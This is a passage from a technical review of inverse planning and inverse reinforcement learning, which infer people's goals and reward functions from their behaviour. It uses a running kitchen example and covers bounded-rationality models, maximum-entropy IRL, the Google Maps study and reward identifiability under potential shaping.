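*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* assigns probabilities to whole policies and updates them during a single episode, so an observer who has seen someone make an odd choice expects that person to make similar ones. The method predicted people's behaviour as well as models trained to imitate people did, with far less data. It doesn't model the thinking that produces the errors.

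### Search a little, act, search again

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the person's planning as a search that stops early. Whenever their agent has no plan for its current situation, it draws a random budget, the number of states it will examine. It then runs a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each state a score f, the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and always continues from the state with the lowest score. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/τ), where a higher τ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the plan that leads to the last state it picked. It plans again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

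When planning, Ana may have searched only as far ahead as a counter with a hot kettle and a carton of milk, which looks like progress towards almost any hot drink. She would then have carried out that plan, searched again, and found that black coffee didn't need the milk. In this model, only her two searches are random, and the dozen acts follow from them.

The observer can't consider every plan that Ana might have formed, so *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS) keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal, a partial plan for reaching it and a weight. The observer might start with ten particles for tea and ten for coffee. After each of Ana's acts, the observer lowers the weight of particles whose plans predicted a different act. The observer runs the noisy search again only to extend plans that have run out. Standard inverse planning, by contrast,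 has to solve the whole problem for every goal before the first act.

When a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. This is risky if the agent backtracks, because the true goal may have looked unlikely for a while. If every coffee particle has gone by the time Ana returns to the fridge, reweighting the rest cannot bring coffee back. SIPS has an optional step that can recover lost goals. It sometimes proposes a goal close to the agent's current state, and sometimes goes back to roughly where a particle's plan and the agent's behaviour diverged and searches again from there. It uses a standard acceptance rule to choose which proposals to keep, so that they don't distort the probabilities.

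### Keys and gems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants one of three gems in a maze. Some gems are behind locked doors and each key works only once, so the agent can use up its keys and permanently lose access to the gem it wants.

In one run the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It picks up a key that it wouldn't need for the red gem, and the inferred probability that it wants the yellow gem rises. That probability rises further when the agent ignores a second key and unlocks a door. Around step 17 the agent turns back towards the second key, and SIPS switches sharply to blue. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) baseline with Boltzmann noise still gives yellow a high probability after the turn, because an agent that wants yellow could be stepping backwards repeatedly by chance. Cost-based recognition is also slow to switch to blue,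 because any route to blue that includes the detour is much longer than the best one, and the method keeps penalising blue for this.

In another run, the agent should collect two keys at the bottom of the maze but uses its only key on the first door to the blue gem. SIPS drops the red gem as a likely goal when the agent walks past its door, and settles on blue at step 19, as the agent turns towards the blue gem's door. Two steps later, the agent has used its key and can no longer reach the gem. SIPS still infers that blue is the goal, because a short-sighted search that favours places near the goal would lead to this mistake. The IRL baseline ranks red first and its probabilities then stop changing, while the cost-based method eventually gives all three gems the same probability.

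SIPS matched people's judgements better than the IRL baseline did. In a pilot study, eight people (five, according to the supplement) watched ten trajectories, six of them with detours or failures, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the baseline, even though the researchers had chosen the baseline's β to bring its output closer to people's. With so few participants, the 0.89 is a rough figure, but the gap between the two correlations is large.

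### Accuracy and speed

The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a trajectory, with the average computing time per step in brackets. All the trajectories came from an imperfect planner of the kind that SIPS assumes.

| Domain | Goals | SIPS | IRL | Cost-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67% (2.3 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 100% (7.7 s) |
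| Keys and gems | 3 | 70% (0.9 s) | 33% (133 s) | 83% (3.1 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 97% (4.4 s) | 53% (61 s) | 100% (39 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 80% (27 s) | 5% (1,040 s) | 100% (330 s) |

IRL did no better than guessing in two domains, mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. The taxi problem has 125 states, but the server problem has about 10³⁰. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the IRL program the states that the trajectories would visit, it scored 75%, 93% and 100% in the three larger domains. Its low scores without this information are therefore weak evidence of how well Boltzmann noise models behaviour.

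Cost-based recognition ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every domain, even though the agents planned the way SIPS assumes, but it took three to twelve times as long per step. When the methods were compared by the average probability they gave to the true goal, each did better in two domains. Most of these domains don't allow irreversible failure, so the figures largely leave out the situation where SIPS has the clearest advantage. An observer with a recording of Ana, three candidate goals and plenty of time might do better with the cost-based method. SIPS makes more sense for an observer who has to keep up with her live or suspects her plan has already failed.

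Five people also produced 30 trajectories each, half in the keys-and-gems puzzle and half in block spelling, by choosing actions from a menu to reach an assigned goal. After three quarters of a trajectory, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in keys-and-gems and 73% in block spelling, where guessing would give 33% and 20%. On simulated agents that matched its assumptions, it had scored 73% and 87%. The study reports only SIPS's results on the human trajectories, so it doesn't show whether another method would have done better.

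Accuracy also depends on the budget the observer assumes. SIPS normally assumed that agents examined 38 states on average. When agents in keys and gems examined only about eight, SIPS ranked the true goal first 53% of the time with its normal assumption and 73% of the time with the right one. Goals can be hard to infer even with the right assumptions. When the block-spelling agents judged their progress only by counting the unfinished parts of the word, SIPS scored 37%, even though it correctly assumed they were doing so.

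SIPS still needs a finite list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this restriction by inferring short computer programs that can describe subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. It also allows for limited planning, both in choosing tasks and in choosing the movements to carry them out.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) keeps SIPS's particles but replaces its agent model with a near-optimal Boltzmann agent to predict how long people choose to watch someone. Players looking for treasure could either move or spend a turn watching a computer-controlled character, whose route might reveal the location of an amulet the players needed. Across four experiments, the predicted and actual numbers of turns spent watching correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. Assuming a near-optimal agent was reasonable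 here because nearly all the characters were experts.

### Mistaken goals and careless movements

Ana's trip to the fridge could also have started with the wrong goal. She might have wanted coffee but briefly gone about making tea, as she used to. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend the SIPS agent so that it can make mistakes in its goals, plans and actions. At each step, its goal has a small chance of changing to a similar one, or changing back. Its plans can still be short-sighted, and it can accidentally do something it didn't plan.

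They tested the model against people's judgements in two experiments, each with 16 trajectories. Its probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in keys and gems (18 people) and 0.86 in block spelling (27 people). In one spelling trajectory, an agent trying to write "pear" stacks the letters as "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the pile, but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

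Alanqary and colleagues then removed one kind of mistake at a time from the model. Without short-sighted plans, it did poorly on bad plans in keys and gems, and without slips, it did poorly on slips. However, the simpler models did slightly better than the full model on gem trajectories that contained only slips, and the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the spelling task. The detours in those plans lasted only one or two actions, short enough to pass for slips. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, it looks like a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, a bad plan is the more likely explanation.

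People don't seem to need to identify an agent's mistake to infer its goal. After the final two trajectories, participants judged whether the agent had made a mistake. They spotted 81% of the mistakes in keys and gems and 70% in spelling, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### Routines

Much of what people do in a kitchen is routine. Ana may never have decided to open the fridge, only to "get the drink things out", with the milk following from habit. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an agent that chooses among such routines as well as single actions. (Researchers call the routines *options*.) The agent makes each choice by the Boltzmann formula and then follows the routine until it ends. The observer sees only the actions, and has to add up every way of dividing them into routines:

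P(actions | rewards) = Σ P(actions | routines) × P(routines | rewards)

If the whole trip to the fridge was one routine, it counts as one piece of evidence about what Ana wants instead of six.

Cundy and Filan's main illustration is a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver knows the way to work, and so reaches a landmark next to it by driving to work and then going one square west. An observer who assumes that the driver weighs up every turn may conclude that the driver likes the road past work. In a simulation with about 6.7 million possible reward functions, the model with routines kept giving the true one a high probability as more trips were added, up to five. Under the standard model, that probability kept falling towards zero. When the observer also had to infer the routines, the model with routines gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than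 0.03 under the standard model.

Cundy and Filan also tested the model on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer sees the first few clicks and must tell the player's target from a random article that is equally far away. Adding routines for reaching well-known pages raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%, but an earlier method with hand-crafted features did better. The model fitted the data best with about 150 of these pages, and they think it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

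The test excluded every game in which the player used the back button, because going back would have complicated the definition of a state. So although it shows that routines help predict where people are heading, it doesn't show that they explain backtracking. The test also excluded paths longer than 20 clicks. The number of ways to divide a trajectory into routines can grow exponentially with its length, which would be a serious problem for a detailed twelve-minute recording.

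### Inferring how much someone thinks

SIPS assumes a typical search budget. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead estimates the budget from behaviour, along with the rewards if these are unknown. Its first example is an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star in one maze but settles for the blue one in another, where the orange star is just as many steps away but harder to find. The Boltzmann formula can't explain the difference, because going to the orange star is equally worthwhile in both mazes.

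One approach models the person as an agent that plans for n rounds and then acts on the best answer found so far. The observer tries different values of n and checks which ones fit the observed behaviour. This takes little computation for any procedure that improves its answer round by round, because a single run of 20 rounds also produces the answers for 1 to 19.

In simulated mazes with agents whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20, the budget model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But these agents followed the budget model's assumptions, and its advantage was much smaller with people. One dataset covered 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener picks it out. A speaker who thinks ahead might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple.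 With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse.

Jacob and colleagues' model predicted 44.17% of players' moves in chess, slightly more than the 43.77% predicted by a rival model, which estimated how much players relied on their first instinct over search. The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, in games lasting from less than half a minute to 25 minutes or more. This suggests that the budgets at least partly reflect how much people think. But Jacob and colleagues estimated them for groups of players from tens of thousands of moves, and didn't show that a few minutes of observation are enough to estimate one person's budget.

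### Leaving things out

The agent in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* plans well but considers only part of the scene. Before it acts, it chooses a set C of objects to keep in mind, and then makes the best plan for a world that contains only those objects. The probability of choosing C is

P(C) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias)

The value is what the plan would achieve in the real world, with everything in it. The second term penalizes attention, and the third represents a habit of noticing or overlooking certain things. A driver from southern California, for example, may tend to ignore ice. Ana may have opened the wrong cupboard because she planned as if the other one weren't there.

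The researchers simulated 100 drives by an agent that tended to ignore ice and tried to explain them with IRL. They supplied the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and fitted β, γ, a rate of random actions and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. Modelling the agent as liking ice did not reproduce its behaviour. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original agent, sometimes missed the goal, and largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original had crossed about equally often.

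Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated attention biases about ice and cones well but those about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the value of the plan usually outweighs any habit of ignoring parked cars, so drivers with different habits behave alike.

In a more realistic simulator with scenes from real roads, the estimates levelled off after about 12 minutes of driving. The driving data consisted of 80 nine-second clips, chosen to include a lot of interaction with other vehicles. The observer watched Ana for the same length of time, but she made only a few decisions. The drivers were simulated, their rewards were known, and their attention stayed fixed throughout each clip.

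### Telling the models apart

Each model has its own account of what was in short supply when Ana fetched the milk.

| Model | Scarce resource | Why she fetched the milk |
|---|---|---|
| SIPS | Search before each stretch of action | She had planned only that far |
| Three kinds of mistake | Search, a steady goal, control of movement | She planned badly, briefly pursued tea, or slipped |
| Routines | Effort of weighing up single actions | It was part of a routine for making drinks |
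| Inferred budget | Rounds of thinking, varying by person and situation | She stopped thinking too soon |
| Attention | Number of things kept in mind | She left out something that made it pointless |

One trip to the fridge isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The person could also have had a false belief about what was in the cupboard, or a preference that changed as the choice got closer.

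An observer who could change the task would learn more. Giving Ana a card that lists the steps for making coffee would leave her with less to plan but the same physical work. If a limited search caused the detour, the card should make it less likely, whereas an agent with ordinary Boltzmann noise would behave as before. Hurrying her should make a limited search worse, as the chess results suggest. If the detour is a routine, it should appear in the same form whether she makes tea, coffee or soup. An attention bias should depend on what is in the room, so the observer could test for one by moving the jar or putting something conspicuous next to it. Recording where she looks would help to distinguish an object she never noticed from one she saw but failed to plan for.

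Traces of the planning itself would be more direct evidence. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents that click to reveal rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path. The observer had to infer how many levels ahead the agent planned and how many revealed rewards it could remember, choosing among six combinations. The observer's accuracy was 17% on trees with two levels, the same as guessing, and 88% on trees with five. Making coffee doesn't require much looking ahead, so it may reveal little about how far ahead Ana can plan.

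## Estimating preferences as a reward function

Suppose the observer has settled on a model of how Ana plans and is sure that she wanted coffee. The observer still knows little about what she would prefer tomorrow, when the jar is empty and she can have either hot water now or filter coffee in ten minutes. A goal only separates the outcomes she is aiming for from the rest, while a reward function also captures trade-offs, such as how long she would wait for a better drink.

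Most methods build the reward from *features*, quantities the observer can measure, such as the minutes spent and a taste rating from 0 to 5. Each feature has a weight θ, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r = θ(minutes) × minutes + θ(taste) × taste

If the weights are −0.5 per minute and 1 per point of taste, an extra point of taste is worth two minutes to Ana. The observer can apply the same weights to drinks they have never seen her make.

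### Choosing among rewards that fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first described all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every state, the agent's action is worth at least as much as any alternative. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because then no action is better than any other. The observer therefore needs a further rule to choose among the reward functions that fit.

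According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell's rule was to pick the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This works badly for Ana, who took the milk out and put it back unopened. Under any plausible weights, that is worse than leaving the milk in the fridge, so no plausible reward makes her behaviour beat the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's expected reward then depends only on its average discounted total of each feature. If a robot makes Ana's drinks with the same average waiting time and taste as when she makes them herself, it does as well by her standards, whatever her weights are. The robot can therefore imitate her without learning what she prefers. Matching these averages doesn't fully determine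 how to imitate her, though, because waiting four minutes every day gives the same average as alternating between no wait and eight minutes.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer a probability distribution over reward functions by applying inverse planning to weights instead of goals. Because there are infinitely many possible weights, a program samples them, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. When the recording is short, the result depends heavily on the prior, so an observer who starts out believing that people dislike waiting will still mostly believe it after watching Ana for twelve minutes.

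### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also match feature totals, but they add a rule that picks out one answer. Among all the ways of spreading probability over whole paths that give the right average features, they choose the most random one, since it assumes the least beyond the data. The result is a Boltzmann formula for paths:

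P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

Here f lists the path's feature totals, θ·f is their weighted sum, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has no separate β because larger weights have the same effect as a higher β.

Ramachandran and Amir score one action at a time, which gives different results from scoring whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action formula gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, because the driver has two equally good options at the first junction. It also gives different probabilities for the return trip from B to A, even though the routes are still equally good.

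To find the weights, the observer makes the observed path as probable as possible. The logarithm of its probability is

L(θ) = θ·f(observed) − log Z

The first term changes with the weights at a rate of f(observed). The second changes at a rate of

(1/Z) × Σ f exp(θ·f) = Σ P(path) f

which is the average feature total that the current weights predict. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is therefore the observed features minus the expected ones. If Ana's drink tastes better than the current weights predict, the observer should raise the weight on taste.

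Suppose Ana has three ways to make a drink once the kettle has boiled. She chooses the second after searching the cupboards for four minutes. The observer starts with both weights at zero, which makes all three options equally likely.

| Route | Minutes | Taste | Probability before | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Coffee from the jar | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
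| Filter coffee | 11 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The expected features are 5 minutes and a taste of 3. Ana's were 4 and 4, so the gradient is −1 for minutes and +1 for taste. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become −0.1 and +0.1. The rewards of the three routes are then 0, 0 and −0.6, which give the probabilities in the last column. The expected features are now 3.9 minutes, close to Ana's 4, and a taste of 2.6, so the next update will mainly raise the weight on taste.

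With only one morning's data, the updates never converge. Once the weights make jar coffee the best route, doubling them makes it more probable still, so the estimate moves towards predicting that Ana always chooses it. A prior or data from more mornings would stop this. If Ana had jar coffee on seven mornings out of ten, filter coffee on two and hot water on one, the best-fitting weights would be −0.29 for minutes and 0.78 for taste. A point of taste would then be worth about 2.7 minutes to her.

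A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from each state, which gives the probability of each action there. The second pass works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to calculate how often the agent is expected to visit each state, and multiplies the visits by each state's features. When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 version is only an approximation. According to Rawat and Rust, it makes the agent appear risk-seeking because it maximises the randomness in outcomes as well as in the agent's choices. A later version maximises only the randomness in the agent's choices.

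*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how quickly estimates improve with more data when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories and errors that affect behaviour more count for more. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many trajectories. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Ana's twelve minutes count as one trajectory, however finely the observer divides them.

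### The same formula from hidden tastes

Economists get the same formula by attributing the randomness in Ana's choices to momentary likings that the observer can't see. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, she always chooses the action with the highest value to her, Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the hidden liking.

Suppose each ε is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Action a wins if its total value is some number x and every other action's total is lower. Multiplying these probabilities and adding them up over all x gives

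P(a) = ∫ exp(Q(a) − x) exp(−S exp(−x)) dx = exp(Q(a)) / S

where S is the sum of exp(Q(a′)) over all the actions. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If the hidden likings vary more widely, β is lower.

The two approaches also agree about the future. In both, the value of being in a state is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

and the value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. To an economist, V(s) is how well Ana can expect to do before she knows what she will fancy. In maximum-entropy IRL, it is her expected reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give every trajectory the same probability, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart. Transport researchers use the same equations under a third name, recursive logit, as Tran, Bui and Mai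 (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, point out.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Ana. If she makes tea one morning when coffee has the higher estimated value, the economists' model implies that she wanted tea that day. An observer who treats her choice as noise might take the tea for a mistake and hand her a coffee.

The Gumbel assumption is largely a convenience. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed likings would give no simple formula, and that researchers assume the likings are independent over time mainly to keep the computation manageable. Independence means that Ana's taste for tea is redrawn at every step, whereas a real craving would probably last from the first cupboard to the second.

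### From taxi drivers to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS units recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving, which the researchers split into about 13,000 trips averaging roughly 14 minutes. The 22 features were the miles of each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. The program learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

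On average, 78.8% of the distance matched the driver's actual route, compared with 77.7% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a prediction based only on travel time. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.8% for the action-by-action model and 43.1% for the travel-time prediction. Most of the improvement over travel time therefore came from estimating preferences at all, rather than from the choice of IRL method.

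Google later applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million training trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes this as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. The researchers learned a reward rather than a policy because a policy would have to cover every combination of road and destination, whereas one set of road rewards, combined with an ordinary route search, works for any destination.

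The main measure was how often the suggested route exactly matched the route someone took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned version of the fastest route to 49.6% with IRL, a reported relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, the relative improvement was 24.1%. The new algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for mopeds and scooters, and the threshold for statistical significance was unusually loose (0.122, where 0.05 is common).

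The algorithm treats travellers as if they weigh all possible paths for a limited number of steps and assume the best route after that. A limit of 10 steps gave the best routes, and the researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way.

These scores measure prediction, and it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects travellers' preferences. In nine test cities, a reward with a few thousand parameters raised the share of exact matches from 42.7% to 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment raised it to 50.3%. The separate parameters can reflect a real preference for a street, but they can also compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The program learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the penalty for private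 roads. This improved the predicted routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. The travellers were also using Google's navigation, so some of their routes may reflect the app's directions.

### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose the observer knows Ana's β, her discount factor γ and exactly how the kitchen works. Suppose they have also watched her so often that they know her whole policy. They still can't work out her reward function. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities gives

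log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

If Ana takes out the milk 73% of the time and leaves it 27% of the time, then at β = 1 taking it out is worth about 1 more than leaving it, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. The two values could be 2 and 1, or 102 and 101, since only the difference affects what she does.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much this leaves open. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any value V(s) for each state and still find a reward function that produces the observed policy:

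r(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

If the observer doesn't know β, behaviour doesn't determine the *scale* of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. A *shift*, which adds the same constant to every reward, also leaves behaviour unchanged because it raises the value of every action equally. The constant must still apply after Ana has finished her drink, since receiving it only while she was in the kitchen would give her a reason to stay longer.

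The remaining freedom is called *potential shaping*. The observer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ana now gets a bonus for moving into a state with a high potential and pays it back when she leaves. Suppose that there are three states: Ana is at the counter, she has the milk out, or she has finished. Once she has finished, her reward is zero from then on. Two reward functions give very different pictures of her:

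| State | Action | Next state | Chore reward | Treat reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the counter | Make black coffee | Finished | 3 | 3 |
| At the counter | Fetch milk | Milk out | −1 | 3.5 |
| Milk out | Make white coffee | Finished | 4 | −1 |
| Milk out | Make tea with milk | Finished | 3 | −2 |

Under the chore reward, Ana dislikes fetching milk but enjoys milky drinks. Under the treat reward, she enjoys fetching milk but dislikes milky drinks. The treat reward equals the chore reward plus a shaping term whose potential is 5 when the milk is out and 0 in the other states, with γ = 0.9.

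Both rewards lead to the same policy. With the milk out, white coffee is worth 1 more than tea in either case, so at β = 1 she makes it 73% of the time. The value of having the milk out is log(e⁴ + e³) = 4.31 under the chore reward and log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.69 under the treat reward. At the counter, fetching milk is therefore worth

−1 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 2.88 (chore)

3.5 + 0.9 × (−0.69) = 2.88 (treat)

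Black coffee is worth 3 under both rewards, so she fetches milk 47% of the time whichever one is true. The observer could not work out which it is from any number of mornings in this kitchen.

The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s). The new value of an action is then

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

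The potentials of the next states cancel. Every action in state s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the action probabilities stay the same and the value of the state also falls by Φ(s), as supposed. Kang gives this proof in full. Conversely, when β, γ and the dynamics are known, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by shaping. Kang credits that result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. Shifting every reward by the same constant is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

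### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who only wants to predict Ana's behaviour in the same kitchen can use either reward. Both also predict the same response if the rewards change by a known amount. For example, a bonus worth 1 for fetching milk would raise the value of fetching it to 3.88 under both. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 that identifies other questions that have the same answer under every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

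Predictions can go wrong when the results of actions change. Suppose Ana knows the fridge is empty and that looking in it will leave her no time for a drink. Going to fetch milk now leads straight to the finished state, so it is worth −1 under the chore reward and 3.5 under the treat reward. Black coffee is still worth 3. The predicted chance that she goes to the fridge is 2% under the chore reward and 62% under the treat reward.

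A helper can make things worse for Ana even if the kitchen stays the same. Starting at the counter has a value of 3.64 under both rewards, but starting with the milk already out has a value of 4.31 under the chore reward and −0.69 under the treat reward. A robot that puts the milk out before Ana comes down would therefore leave her better off if the chore reward is correct and worse off if the treat reward is.

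Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with this kind of failure. Fu and colleagues used an imitation method to teach a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. The reward this method learns depends on how the body moves, and when they disabled two of the ant's legs, it failed completely. With a reward learned by adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from the shaping term, the ant could learn a new crawling gait.

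Economists often estimate preferences to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. In another example from Rawat and Rust, researchers estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the country's high tax on new cars. They predicted that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These predictions depend on the assumptions used to choose one reward from the many that fit. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict routes after a toll or a road closure. They find little evidence from actual transport interventions.

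### Information that can settle the reward

One solution is to assume a known reward for one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. In a model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is known. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this assumption is enough to recover all the other rewards if the policy, the dynamics and γ are also known.

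Suppose the observer knows that black coffee is worth 3 to Ana and white coffee 4. The value of each state is the value of its anchor action minus the logarithm of that action's probability (at β = 1). Having the milk out is therefore worth 4 − log 0.731 = 4.31, and being at the counter is worth 3 − log 0.53 = 3.64. Fetching milk has a probability of 0.47, so its value is 3.64 + log 0.47 = 2.88. Subtracting the discounted value of having the milk out, 0.9 × 4.31, recovers the chore's immediate reward of −1.

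If the observer had wrongly assumed that white coffee was worth −1, the same steps would have produced the treat reward, which would have fitted the data just as well. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions when conditions change. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is especially important for anyone who wants to use the reward to help Ana.

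The option to stop is often a more natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers that set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. For Ana, the equivalent would be leaving the kitchen without a drink. To use this anchor, the observer would have to assume that leaving was worth the same to her however long she had already searched.

Adversarial IRL is designed to separate reward from potential without an anchor. Kang shows that it can do so only under four conditions. The reward must depend only on the state, actions must have deterministic results, the possible moves must connect the states in a suitable way, and training must reach an exact optimum. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. In Ana's kitchen, the first condition would rule out a dislike of the act of fetching milk.

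The observer can also watch Ana under different conditions. It would help to watch her with the empty fridge, where the two rewards predict very different behaviour, or on a morning when she discounts the future more heavily. At γ = 0.5, the chore reward predicts that she will fetch milk 14% of the time, and the treat reward predicts 54%. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can identify the reward up to a constant shift.

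*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines "sufficiently different" exactly, in terms of potentials. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward, the observer can't tell that reward from the original. Ana's three-state kitchen fails this test even with two discount factors. The observer can rule out the treat reward but can't detect a bonus that Ana gets at the counter whatever she does there, because she always starts there and never comes back.

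Even when two environments identify the reward in principle, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the environments are too similar. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to such errors. For some purposes, the observer may not need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust report that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the environments under which an estimated reward that isn't fully identified will still work in a new one.

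A deadline can also provide the missing information without changing the kitchen. If Ana has time for only one more action, fetching milk brings her no drink, just as with the empty fridge. Comparing what she does then with what she does when she has plenty of time shows how much she wants the milk for what she can do with it later. Cao and colleagues prove that such comparisons can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same throughout the episode and the observer knows what the final state is worth. When the result of each action is certain, a sufficiently long episode is enough if Ana can wait in her starting state and reach every other state from it. The observer still needs many recordings to learn how her choices change as time runs out.

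Results from 2026 extend this theory but still need such assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove identifiability results for continuous states and actions, such as the position of a hand, whereas earlier proofs covered finite lists. Rawat and Rust describe another 2026 result that replaces the anchor action with a weaker requirement. The observer only needs to know a way of choosing actions that gives an average reward of zero in every state.

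All these comparisons assume that Ana's reward function is the same in both situations. When she is late for work, she may discount the future more heavily, but she may also care less about how her coffee tastes. If the observer attributes the whole change in her behaviour to γ, they will get her preferences wrong. They also need to know how she turns preferences into actions, because otherwise more reward functions would fit the same behaviour.

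## Modelling particular biases together with preferences

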